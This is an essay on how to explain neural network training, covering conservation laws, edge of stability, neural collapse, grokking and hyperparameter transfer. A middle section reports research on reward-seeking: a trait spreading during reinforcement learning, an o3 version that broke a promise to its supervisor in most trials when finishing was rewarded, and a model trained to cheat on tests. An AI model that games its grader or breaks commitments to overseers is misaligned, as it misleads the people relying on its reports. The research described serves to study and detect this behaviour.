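At the end of training, $ab = 2$ and $a^2 - b^2 = 3$. The only solutions are $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $a = -2$, $b = -1$. Since $a^2$ can never fall below 3, $a$ can't pass through zero to reach −2. Training also can't stop before then, because both slopes are zero only where $ab = 2$ or where both weights are zero. So it must end at $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, and we didn't need to work out the path.

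The reason is a symmetry. If we multiply $a$ by some number and divide $b$ by the same number, $ab$ doesn't change, so neither does the loss. If we increase $a$ by a tiny fraction $\varepsilon$ and reduce $b$ by the same fraction, the loss changes by $\varepsilon\,(a\,\partial L/\partial a - b\,\partial L/\partial b)$, which must therefore be zero. Gradient descent changes each weight at a rate equal to minus the loss's slope with respect to that weight, so $a\,da/dt = b\,db/dt$, and $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant. This argument works for any loss that depends only on $ab$, whatever the training data.

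Units that replace negative sums with zero have the same symmetry between their incoming and outgoing weights. During continuous training, the sum of the squares of a unit's incoming weights minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights stays constant. For $h$, this difference is $2^2 + (-0.5)^2 - 3^2 = -4.75$. If a network starts with weights close to zero, the difference stays close to zero. So if training from such a start produced a unit with the same effect as $h$, its incoming weights would be about 2.41 and −0.60 and its outgoing weight about 2.49. The symmetry explains why training would produce this version rather than any of the equivalent ones.

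Real training takes steps of a definite size. At the start of the example, the slope is 0 for $a$ and about −3.46 for $b$. A step of size 0.1 leaves $a$ unchanged and moves $b$ to 0.346, so $a^2 - b^2$ falls from 3 to 2.88. In general, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by $1 - \eta^2(ab-2)^2$. With steps of 0.1 throughout, training ends at about $a = 1.96$ and $b = 1.02$. Daniel Kunin and colleagues showed in *Neural Mechanics* (2021) that other common features of training, such as weight decay, also make these quantities drift, and derived formulas for the drift.

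This conservation law is a constraint in Lange's sense, a principle that would have held even if the ordinary causal laws had been different, if we think of the loss as playing the part of the forces. If we checked the losses one by one, it would look like a coincidence that they all conserve $a^2 - b^2$, but the symmetry they share explains why they do. Researchers can also test this by changing the loss, whereas physicists can't change the law of gravity. But the conservation law fails if we change the rule for updating the weights, even if we only replace continuous movement with small steps. So it limits what different data and losses can do, but only under one way of training.

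It also has the problem that Craver and Povich found in Lange's examples. If we know that training ended with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, and that $b$ started at 0, we can deduce that $a$ started at $\sqrt{3}$ (given that it was positive), but the final weights don't explain the starting ones.

### The edge of stability

Large steps can do more than make a conserved quantity drift. Suppose that, in one direction, the loss near its lowest point is $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, where $w$ is the distance from that point and $\lambda$ is the curvature. The slope is $\lambda w$, so one step of gradient descent takes $w$ to

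$$
w - \eta\lambda w = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w.
$$

With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, each step multiplies $w$ by −0.5, so the weight overshoots the lowest point but lands closer to it. With a curvature of 25, each step multiplies $w$ by −1.5, so a weight that starts at a distance of 1 goes to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375. The boundary between converging and diverging is a curvature of $2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

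Training can work even when the curvature is slightly above this limit. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks with gradient descent on the whole data set at every step and measured the curvature in the direction where it was greatest. It rose until it reached $2/\eta$ and then hovered just above. From then on the loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. When they reduced the step size partway through a run, the curvature began to rise again towards the new, higher limit.

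The network $a \cdot b \cdot x$ shows one way training can recover from overshooting. Where $ab = 2$, the greatest curvature is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 5 for the weights 2 and 1. With a step size of 0.45, the curvature limit for stability is about 4.44, so those weights are unstable. If training starts nearby, at $a = 2$ and $b = 1.05$, the error in $ab$ alternates in sign and its size grows from 0.1 to about 0.58. But each step also shrinks $a^2 - b^2$, faster when the error is large. As the two weights become more equal, the curvature falls. Once it is below the limit, the oscillations shrink, and training settles at about $a = 1.69$ and $b = 1.18$, where the curvature is about 4.26. Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee (2023) derived a similar effect for more general networks in *Self-Stabilization*, under certain assumptions about the loss.

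This explains why the curvature doesn't stay far above $2/\eta$. It doesn't explain why the curvature rises to that limit, which has no generally accepted explanation. It is also less clear what happens when each step uses a small random sample of the data, as in most practical training, because the curvature then often levels off below $2/\eta$. Simon and colleagues list the edge of stability as a simple empirical law, along with Snell's law of refraction and Hooke's law of springs. We can use it to explain why a network trained with smaller steps ended up with a greater curvature, although the rise in curvature still needs explaining.

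### Neural collapse

In the example before last, the final weights depended on where training started, but some features of trained networks hardly seem to depend on it. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho (2020) found one when they kept training image classifiers that already got practically every training image right. For each image, they looked at the numbers that the network computes just before its output layer, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The points for training images in the same class, such as cats, moved together until they nearly coincided. The classes also spread out until they were all equally far apart, so three classes would lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Papyan and colleagues called this neural collapse and found it in three types of network on seven sets of images.

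To explain it, theorists pretend that training can put each image's point anywhere, with a penalty for points far from the centre. Suppose the points for cat images are scattered. Moving them all to their average position can't raise the usual loss for classifiers, and it lowers the penalty. So the best arrangement has one point for each class.

The even spacing follows from a limit on how far apart directions can be. Take $C$ arrows of length 1 from the centre, one for each class. If we add them up, the square of the total length is

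$$
C + C(C-1) \times (\text{average cosine of the angle between two arrows}).
$$

A square can't be negative, so the average cosine can't be lower than $-1/(C-1)$. When the arrows are evenly spaced, every pair's cosine equals this limit. With ten classes, the cosine is −1/9, which is an angle of about 96 degrees.

Zhihui Zhu and colleagues (2021) proved that in such a model, gradient descent can go lower from any other arrangement where the slope is zero. The result is an equilibrium explanation because nearly every starting point leads to the same arrangement, apart from rotations. But the arrangement still depends on the conditions of training. The proof assumes that every class has the same number of images, and Cong Fang and colleagues (2021) showed that if the numbers are unequal enough, the small classes end up at the same point. Similarly, in Fisher's argument, the resources needed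 to raise sons and daughters affected where the population settled.

The pretence also limits what the theory can explain. A large network may well be able to map each training image to any point, but it wasn't trained on new images, so the theory doesn't explain why it classifies them correctly. The theory also doesn't carry over easily to language models. Spacing $C$ points evenly requires $C - 1$ dimensions, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens may have only a few thousand.

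### Do different networks learn the same things?

Some researchers think that networks converge much more broadly, on similar representations of the world, where a representation is the set of numbers a network computes for an input. We can't compare two networks unit by unit, because what one unit does in the first network may be spread over several in the second. So researchers usually compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Simon Kornblith and colleagues (2019) compared networks this way and found that those trained from different random starts had layers that matched.

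Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared language models with image models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). For each picture, they found the ten closest pictures according to an image model and the ten closest captions according to a language model, then counted how many neighbours matched. Better language models agreed more with the image models. Even the highest agreement was only about 0.16, or 1.6 matching neighbours out of ten, but this is well above chance, which would give about 0.1 matching neighbours with a thousand pictures. Huh and colleagues suggested that few representations would work for a network that has to do many tasks well.

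Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026) found that the answer depends on how researchers measure similarity. Some measures compare the whole pattern of distances between inputs, and these give larger networks higher scores even if the networks have nothing in common. For example, if two very wide networks placed every input at random, all the inputs would be almost equally far apart in both, so the two patterns would look nearly the same. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores they got after shuffling the inputs, most of the convergence in the overall pattern disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs were neighbours, though not in how far apart the neighbours were.

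So some agreement still needs explaining, but less than people thought. Simon and colleagues compare behaviour shared by many networks to the universality of critical points, and suggest that such behaviour shows which phenomena need an explanation. That seems the right way to use the comparison for now, because physicists can derive why the differences between water and carbon dioxide don't matter near the critical point, but nobody has done this for image models and language models. Developers also train many models on much the same web pages, so two such models are not independent evidence, just as French and Spanish are not independent evidence for a universal of grammar.

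### Traits that spread during training

Language models usually go through a further stage of training called reinforcement learning. The model answers a question several times, a grader (often a program) scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers often explain a habit the model picked up during this stage by borrowing from biology and saying that training selected it.

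A habit can spread even if the grader doesn't reward it. Sober illustrates this with a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through a series of ever smaller holes. If the smallest balls happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy selects them for their size.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call such a trait a hitchhiker. Suppose a user offers a hint with every question and the grader rewards only correct answers. In one step, training makes each correct answer 1.2 times as likely as before and each wrong one 0.8 times as likely:

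| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, follows the hint | 40% | 48% |
| Correct, ignores the hint | 10% | 12% |
| Wrong, follows the hint | 10% | 8% |
| Wrong, ignores the hint | 40% | 32% |

The share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 56%, because the hints were usually right. In general, the average level $T$ of a trait changes by

$$
\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s),
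$$

where $s$ is how strongly an answer shows the trait and $\omega$ is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance is the average of $\omega s$ minus the product of the two averages, here 0.56 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.06. This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 for evolving populations. Biologists need a second term because offspring can differ from their parents. An answer that follows the hint does so whichever version of the model gives it, so here the second term is zero.

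Soubki and colleagues tested this on a model with half a billion weights. They trained versions of it on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints that were right between 10% and 90% of the time, then tested them with wrong hints. The versions whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. With four options, following a hint that is right half the time gives more correct answers in training than guessing does. The Price equation closely matched how hint-following grew.

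But that match is a weak test, because the equation holds for any change in probabilities, whatever caused it. To calculate $\omega$, Soubki and colleagues needed the model as it was after each step, so the equation can't explain why the correct answers became more likely, and we couldn't have used it to predict the habit before training. The habit developed because the hints were often right. We know this because Soubki and colleagues changed how often the hints were right and got a different result.

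Soubki and colleagues' example from nature is a little awkward. They treat the male long-tailed widowbird's tail, which is about half a metre long, as a hitchhiker on other signs of fitness. But when the biologist Malte Andersson glued extra length onto some males' tails in 1982, those males attracted more mates, so long tails seem to have directly helped males reproduce.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues try to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. They call their framework Trait Selection Decomposition. It implies that training on a wider variety of tasks, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

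*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to show why the variety of training tasks might matter. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 1% of its attempts, and those attempts score higher than the others. Training makes such thinking more common, but it also improves the model's ordinary skill at each task. Once ordinary attempts score just as well, thinking about the grader no longer has an advantage. If thinking about the grader helps with every kind of task while each ordinary skill helps with only one, adding more kinds of task makes such thinking spread faster without speeding up the improvement in ordinary skills. The rarer such thinking is at the start, the more kinds of task are needed for it to become common before ordinary skills catch up. The result depends on assumptions that nobody has checked in a large model, such as how well each habit carries over from one task to another.

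### Did training make o3 favour its grader?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's model o3. They used versions that OpenAI had saved at four points in a run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that does what its grader rewards behaves like one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

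To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other set reversed these preferences. If both copies write code in the style the grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader.

They described two conflicting preferences because describing one had not worked. For example, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents claiming that EU law required a certain style of code. It adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must want to obey the law. The two-sided method did better, usually identifying the right party in tests on models trained to please a known one, although it had trouble with a model trained to please users.

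Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 followed the grader more than earlier versions did. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two. Results changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership.

Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise after reading that the grader rewarded one thing and the leadership wanted the other:

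| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. So the documents made a difference mainly when they described a grader that rewards honesty.

This is good evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader's preferences, but weaker evidence about why. Højmark and colleagues considered other reasons for the trend, such as later versions recalling the documents better, and found none adequate. But they intervened on what the model had read about the grader, not on the reinforcement learning through which selection is supposed to work. They came closer to doing that with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. In one comparison of coding styles,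 the documents shifted the ordinary model towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points and the cheating model by 86.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered. But if both results are right, reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model favour its grader. A selection account should therefore specify which features of the training do, as van der Weij and colleagues are trying to.

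Even a complete account of what training rewards may not settle what a model is aiming at. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that would do equally well in training. If two motives lead to the same answers, they get the same grade. *Fitness-Seekers* therefore combines selection with a second factor, how likely each pattern of thought was to arise in the first place. This factor plays the same role as the starting weights in the network $a \cdot b \cdot x$, where weights of 2 and 1 gave the same loss as 4 and 1/2.

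### Explaining by shape

Some philosophers think that large networks call for explanations that don't cite causes. Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that causal explanations of deep networks fail because the units are so interconnected that nobody can change one without disturbing the rest. That seems wrong as a general claim, since researchers set chosen units to new values when they look for circuits. Grimsley may still be right that nobody could take in all the causal relations in a large network at once. Grimsley also finds that many non-causal accounts fail, and attributes this to flaws in existing theories of explanation.

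Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, makes a more modest case. He thinks that we can explain some of what networks do by their topology, meaning how their parts connect or other features of shape that survive stretching and bending. He adopts four conditions from the philosopher Daniel Kostić:

1. The network has a certain topological property.
2. It has a certain empirical property, such as failing at a task.
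3. If the topological property had been different, the empirical one would have been different too.
4. The first fact answers the question why the second holds.

His example comes from a 2014 essay by Christopher Olah. A network has to separate class A, the numbers from −1/3 to 1/3, from class B, the numbers from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. If each layer has only one unit, and the unit's output always rises with its weighted input, each layer either keeps the numbers in order or reverses them. Class A therefore stays in the middle however many layers there are. The last layer can only cut the line in two, so it can't put A on one side and all of B on the other. With two hidden units the task is possible, because one can switch on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, and a number belongs to A if only the first is on.

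This is a good explanation of why the smaller network fails. Like the mother with 23 strawberries, it couldn't have succeeded, no matter how long it trained or what weights it started with. But Rabiza goes further and concludes that a network with two units would classify the numbers accurately. It could, but training might still fail to find the right weights. He also suggests that data with $n$ dimensions need $n + 1$ hidden units. That can't be true in general, because a single unit is enough if the two classes lie on opposite sides of a line. It is plausible only when one class surrounds the other.

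The activation function matters as well as the number of units. If the hidden unit squared its input, one unit would be enough, since the square of every number in A is at most 1/9 and the square of every number in B is at least 4/9.

We can change the number of units and the function they compute, so on Woodward's theory both are causes of the failure. The same objection applies to the other explanations in this family, because they depend on things researchers can change: starting weights, step sizes, the number of images in each class or the accuracy of hints. Redwood Research even presents its account of selection as a causal graph.

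Rabiza answers that depending on something is different from being produced by it. For example, an ecologist who says that a food web recovers from shocks because of its shape isn't tracing a disturbance from one species to the next. This is true, but it only shows that explanations by shape don't trace causal chains, not that they don't cite causes in Woodward's sense. I think the objection is right that they do cite causes, but they also contain a step that isn't causal, such as the argument that the middle of a line stays in the middle. Without that step, we would know that adding a unit helped but not that every network with one such unit must fail.

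Large networks are a harder case. For example, researchers can calculate the average number of connections between two units and look for a relation with performance. Rabiza accepts that such a correlation would not explain the performance, just as a barometer reading does not explain a storm, unless changing the topology would also change the performance. In Olah's example, we can prove that it would. For a large network, researchers would probably have to rewire and retrain the network, then check that nothing else they changed made the difference.

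## What each kind of explanation lets people predict and change

Neural collapse appears when researchers keep training a network that already gets its training examples right. The same kind of training can also have a stranger result, called grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic and found that a network could memorize its training examples, fail on most other problems for a long time, and then suddenly learn to solve those as well. Researchers have explained grokking both by the mechanism inside the network and by a general principle about training, so we can compare what each explanation is useful for.

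### Adding on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 30 gives 17. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It had memorized these pairs after about 1,400 passes through them, but needed around 10,000 passes to get nearly all the other pairs right.

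From the weights, they worked out that the finished network adds numbers by turning around a circle, much as we add hours on a clock face:

1. It turns each number $a$ into a point on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It represents the point by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$. The whole number $k$ is called the frequency.
2. It combines the points for $a$ and $b$ to get the cosine and sine of the total angle, $w_k(a+b)$. If the two separate angles are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the cosine of the total is $\cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$, and a similar formula gives the sine.
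3. For each possible answer $c$, it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is 1 if $c$ is right and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It does this for the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, adds up the results, and picks the $c$ with the highest total.

With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too high is 112/113 of a full turn away, so it scores 0.998. But on the other four circles the same answer scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all the circles count equally, its total is about 1.4, while the right answer gets 5.

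To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from the network's outputs. The loss rose considerably when they removed any of the five, and removing any of the other 51 did no harm. They also looked at ten combinations of hidden units, two for each of the five frequencies, which should carry the cosine and sine of the total angle:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
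| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the outputs | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten combinations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten combinations | 5.27 |

A network that gave every answer the same probability would have a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. So the network does worse than guessing when those ten combinations are removed, and slightly better than before when everything else is removed.

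Nanda and colleagues then measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at earlier stages of training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually switched to the circle method on the training pairs, while its loss on new pairs stayed high. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the memorized answers faded. This explains how a gradual change inside the network can produce a jump in its accuracy. But to do this, they had to know which frequencies the finished network used, and they couldn't predict when the jump would come.

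### Why the general method wins

The network was trained with weight decay, which pushes weights to be small. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that this pressure is why the network stops relying on memorized answers. Two circuits can produce the same output with weights of different sizes. In the network $a \cdot b \cdot x$, for example, weights of 2 and 1 give the same output as weights of 4 and 1/2, but the squares of the first pair add up to 5 and those of the second to 16.25, so weight decay favours the first pair. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it needs smaller weights for the same output.

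A circuit that memorizes needs larger weights the more examples it has to store, while the size of the weights in the circle method doesn't depend on the number of examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorizing adds 1 to the sum of squared weights for each example, and that the sum for the circle method is always 1,000. Memorizing then has the smaller sum for 500 examples, but not for 5,000. With 5,000 examples the network still memorizes first, because memorizing is quicker to learn, and weight decay then slowly shifts it to the circle method, which is more efficient because its weights are smaller. In a simulation with two ready-made circuits, Varma and colleagues found grokking only when the general circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. If it was less efficient, the network never generalized, and if both circuits were equally fast to learn, the network generalized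 without a delay.

The principle led them to predict effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported:

- **Ungrokking:** If a network has learned the general method and we continue training it on a small enough subset of the same examples, it should go back to memorizing. It did, and below a critical number of examples its accuracy on other pairs fell almost to zero.
- **No effect of the strength of weight decay:** Stronger weight decay makes both circuits more costly but doesn't change which is cheaper. As predicted, the accuracy after ungrokking was almost the same at every strength they tried.
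- **Semi-grokking:** Near the critical number, the two circuits might end up sharing the work. In one run, the network's accuracy on new pairs rose late in training but stopped at 83%.

Ungrokking is the most impressive of these because people wouldn't normally expect a network to lose a correct method just because it sees fewer of the same examples. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence because it clearly happened in few runs (at least 6 of 200), and because the principle also allowed for one circuit to take over completely.

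The mechanism and the principle let us predict the effects of different changes to the same network. We can use the mechanism to predict that removing the frequency 35 will raise the loss, but we can't predict this from the principle because it doesn't involve frequencies. If we take away most of the training pairs, we can use the principle to predict that the network will return to memorizing. The mechanism doesn't help us predict this, because the circle method works equally well however many pairs the network trained on.

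Varma and colleagues' account resembles Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio in that it describes where training ends up and leaves out most of how it gets there, though it cites some causes in Woodward's sense, such as the number of examples. Their work also relied on the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues had found. To measure the general circuit's efficiency, Varma and colleagues needed networks that used only that circuit, which they identified by checking that over 95% of the output came from the waves in Nanda's mechanism. Neither group's account explains why the general circuit is slower to learn.

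### When grokking happens

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, tried to predict when the jump would come. Let $V$ be the sum of the squared weights, $\eta$ the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. Once a network has memorized its examples, the loss has little effect on the weights, and in plain gradient descent each step multiplies them by about $1 - \eta\lambda$. So $V$ shrinks by a fraction of about $2\eta\lambda$ per step. If the network generalizes when $V$ has fallen from $V_{\text{mem}}$ to some threshold $V_\star$, the delay is

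$$
T \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star},
$$

where $\kappa$ corrects for the training method they used, a variant of gradient descent called AdamW. In one-layer transformers they measured $\kappa$ as about 0.24. With a step size of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a fall to a tenth would take about 4,800 steps.

After fitting the constants to one group of runs, they predicted the delays of 26 others with an average error of 18%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. They also removed weight decay or held $V$ fixed just after memorization in six networks. None of these grokked, while all three unaltered networks did. This partly fills the gap that Nanda and colleagues left, but researchers have to measure $\kappa$ again for each network design, and nobody has derived it.

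Other networks have grokked without weight decay. In the experiments in *When Data Falls Short* (2025), the weights grew throughout. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that Kumar and colleagues found the same in 2023. So grokking doesn't require the weights to shrink. But this doesn't show that the general circuit is less efficient, because efficiency compares weights that give the same output, and without weight decay the outputs can grow too.

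Varma and colleagues accepted that their explanation was incomplete and suggested that gradient descent itself may slightly favour efficient circuits. That would not explain the results of *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), in which networks trained without weight decay for up to ten million steps learned to generalize and later lost the ability.

Too much weight decay also prevents grokking. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), tiny networks learned addition modulo 10 in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% with a moderate amount, and in none with ten times that amount.

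### Settings that carry over to larger networks

General principles about training have probably been most useful for choosing hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, such as the step size. Finding good ones means training a network many times, which is too expensive for a large model. Settings chosen on a small model often work badly on a large one, because the best step size depends on the network's width, the number of units in a layer. In *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022), widening a simple network from 256 to 8,192 units changed the best step size about tenfold.

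Suppose a unit adds up inputs of about 1, and one training step changes each of its weights by 0.001 in the direction that raises the sum. With 256 inputs the sum rises by about 0.26, but with 8,192 it rises by about 8.2. Dividing the step size by the number of inputs, which is the network's width, would keep the change the same. But the first layer of a language model, the embedding, looks up a list of numbers for each token and doesn't add anything up across the width, so it would hardly learn if we shrank its steps too. Yang and colleagues therefore use a rule called μP (maximal update parametrization), which adjusts the step size and starting weights of each layer separately. Under this rule, the best settings for a narrow network are close to the best for a wide one.

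They chose settings on a model with 40 million weights and used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model outperformed the published model of that size and was comparable to one twice as large, but it also used a different form of attention and more precise arithmetic, so the settings may not account for all of the improvement. For BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, they tuned a model with 13 million. This took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and the loss was 1.683 instead of 1.731. When they copied settings from the small model without the rule, training failed.

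Yang and colleagues couldn't fully explain why the method is useful. The small model must be wide enough that its best step size would barely change with more width, but its loss must still be well above the large model's, or there would be no point in building the large one. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) suggests that the part of learning that improves with width has little effect on which step size is best.

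The rule now covers more models, but its limits are also clearer. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), researchers have studied it in transformers with up to 10 billion weights, but the first formal proof that step sizes transfer covers only linear networks. *Complete-muE* (2026) extends the approach to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Transferring step sizes to deeper networks is harder. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a step size carried over well to wider image models but not to a much deeper one.

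The usual derivation of the rule also makes assumptions that don't hold in real training, such as that the number of steps is small compared with the width. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between the rule and standard practice to find out why the rule works. Nearly all the benefit came from larger steps in the embedding layer. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) finds that, in long training runs, step sizes transfer well only if weight decay doesn't shrink along with the step size.

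Hempel and Oppenheim's fourth condition requires an explanation's premises to be true, so a derivation from false premises doesn't explain why the rule works, even though developers can use the rule. Interventions like Kalra and Barkeshli's bring us closer to an explanation.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see this rule, along with scaling laws, conservation laws and the edge of stability, as part of an emerging theory they call learning mechanics. The theory would describe how training proceeds in terms of averages over many weights and examples, and make numerical predictions that researchers can check. Simon and colleagues compare the study of hyperparameters to the use of the Reynolds number, which is calculated from a fluid's speed, density and viscosity and the width of the pipe. Engineers use it to predict whether the flow will be turbulent, although they can't work out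 the path of the fluid.

In their comparison, learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability is its biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals is its psychology. They hope that learning mechanics will help interpretability. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's activity, or that a circuit occupies only a small part of the network, and a theory could show when these assumptions are true. It could also explain how circuits develop during training, much as evolution explains why animals have the organs they do. In return, interpretability researchers would find things for theorists to explain.

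This has already happened with modular addition. After Nanda and colleagues found the waves, theorists proved that in an idealized network, the solution that best separates right answers from wrong ones uses every frequency, but the real network used only 5 of 56. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks use far fewer frequencies if they have a trainable embedding or more than one hidden layer. It also proves, for a simplified model of the units, that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

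*Quick Paper Review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, is more sceptical. The reviewer thinks learning mechanics has mostly explained things people already knew, with few practical gains. Hyperparameter transfer is the main exception, but the reviewer says people could have found such rules by experiment or with toy models. The reviewer adds that engineers who build language models report getting no use from the theory, and objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of finding out what a particular network has learned to compute, let alone of auditing it.

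Simon and colleagues anticipated some of this. They don't expect to explain a whole language model soon, but they think "local theories" of parts of the process are already useful, for example in designing better training methods. They also point out that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. The point about toy models seems weak, because solvable toy models are one of the main tools of learning mechanics. The engineers' experience is harder to dismiss, though *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes hyperparameter transfer as extensively used in ordinary language models. However, the paper also notes that transfer helps mainly early in training.

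They largely agree with the reviewer about auditing. They say learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and they leave those questions to interpretability. This division of labour is reasonable, but it helps an auditor only if interpretability can answer them.

### Mechanisms that may hold for one network

Causal accounts have the opposite weakness, because they may not apply beyond the network studied. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one small network, and their measures of progress apply only to that network's task. Another network trained on the same task may use different frequencies, so removing frequency 14 might not affect it. The steps from Dallas to Austin describe one language model and may not describe its successor. An auditor who wants to know about one model may not mind this, but will have to start again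 with the next.

Networks can also differ in method. As McCracken and colleagues recount, Zhong and colleagues found that some networks add modulo a number by taking the midpoint between the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. They called this the "pizza" method and the original the "clock". If the two points are almost opposite each other, as 10 and 66 are on a circle with frequency 1, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The clock method doesn't have this weakness, so we could easily be wrong if we inferred one network's weaknesses from the other's mechanism. Zhong and colleagues also found both methods in the same network.

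Other differences turned out to be less deep. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a network multiplies modulo a number by adding exponents, using a circle as it does for ordinary addition. Earlier work suggested a quite different and less understandable method because researchers had been looking for the wrong kind of wave. Adding exponents works for the numbers from 1 to 112 because each is a power of 3 modulo 113. For example, 9 × 27 is $3^2 \times 3^3 = 3^5 = 243$, which is 17 modulo 113. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found much the same mechanism in a model that gives its answers as images.

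McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are both versions of one method. Each unit responds to a group of possible answers, and combining several groups leaves only one answer. In the same way, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The groups in the networks are only approximate, but the researchers found the same pattern across the designs they tested. This more general account lets us predict that a new network will probably need only a handful of frequencies. We would still have to look inside the network to find out which frequencies it uses, and so which changes would break it.
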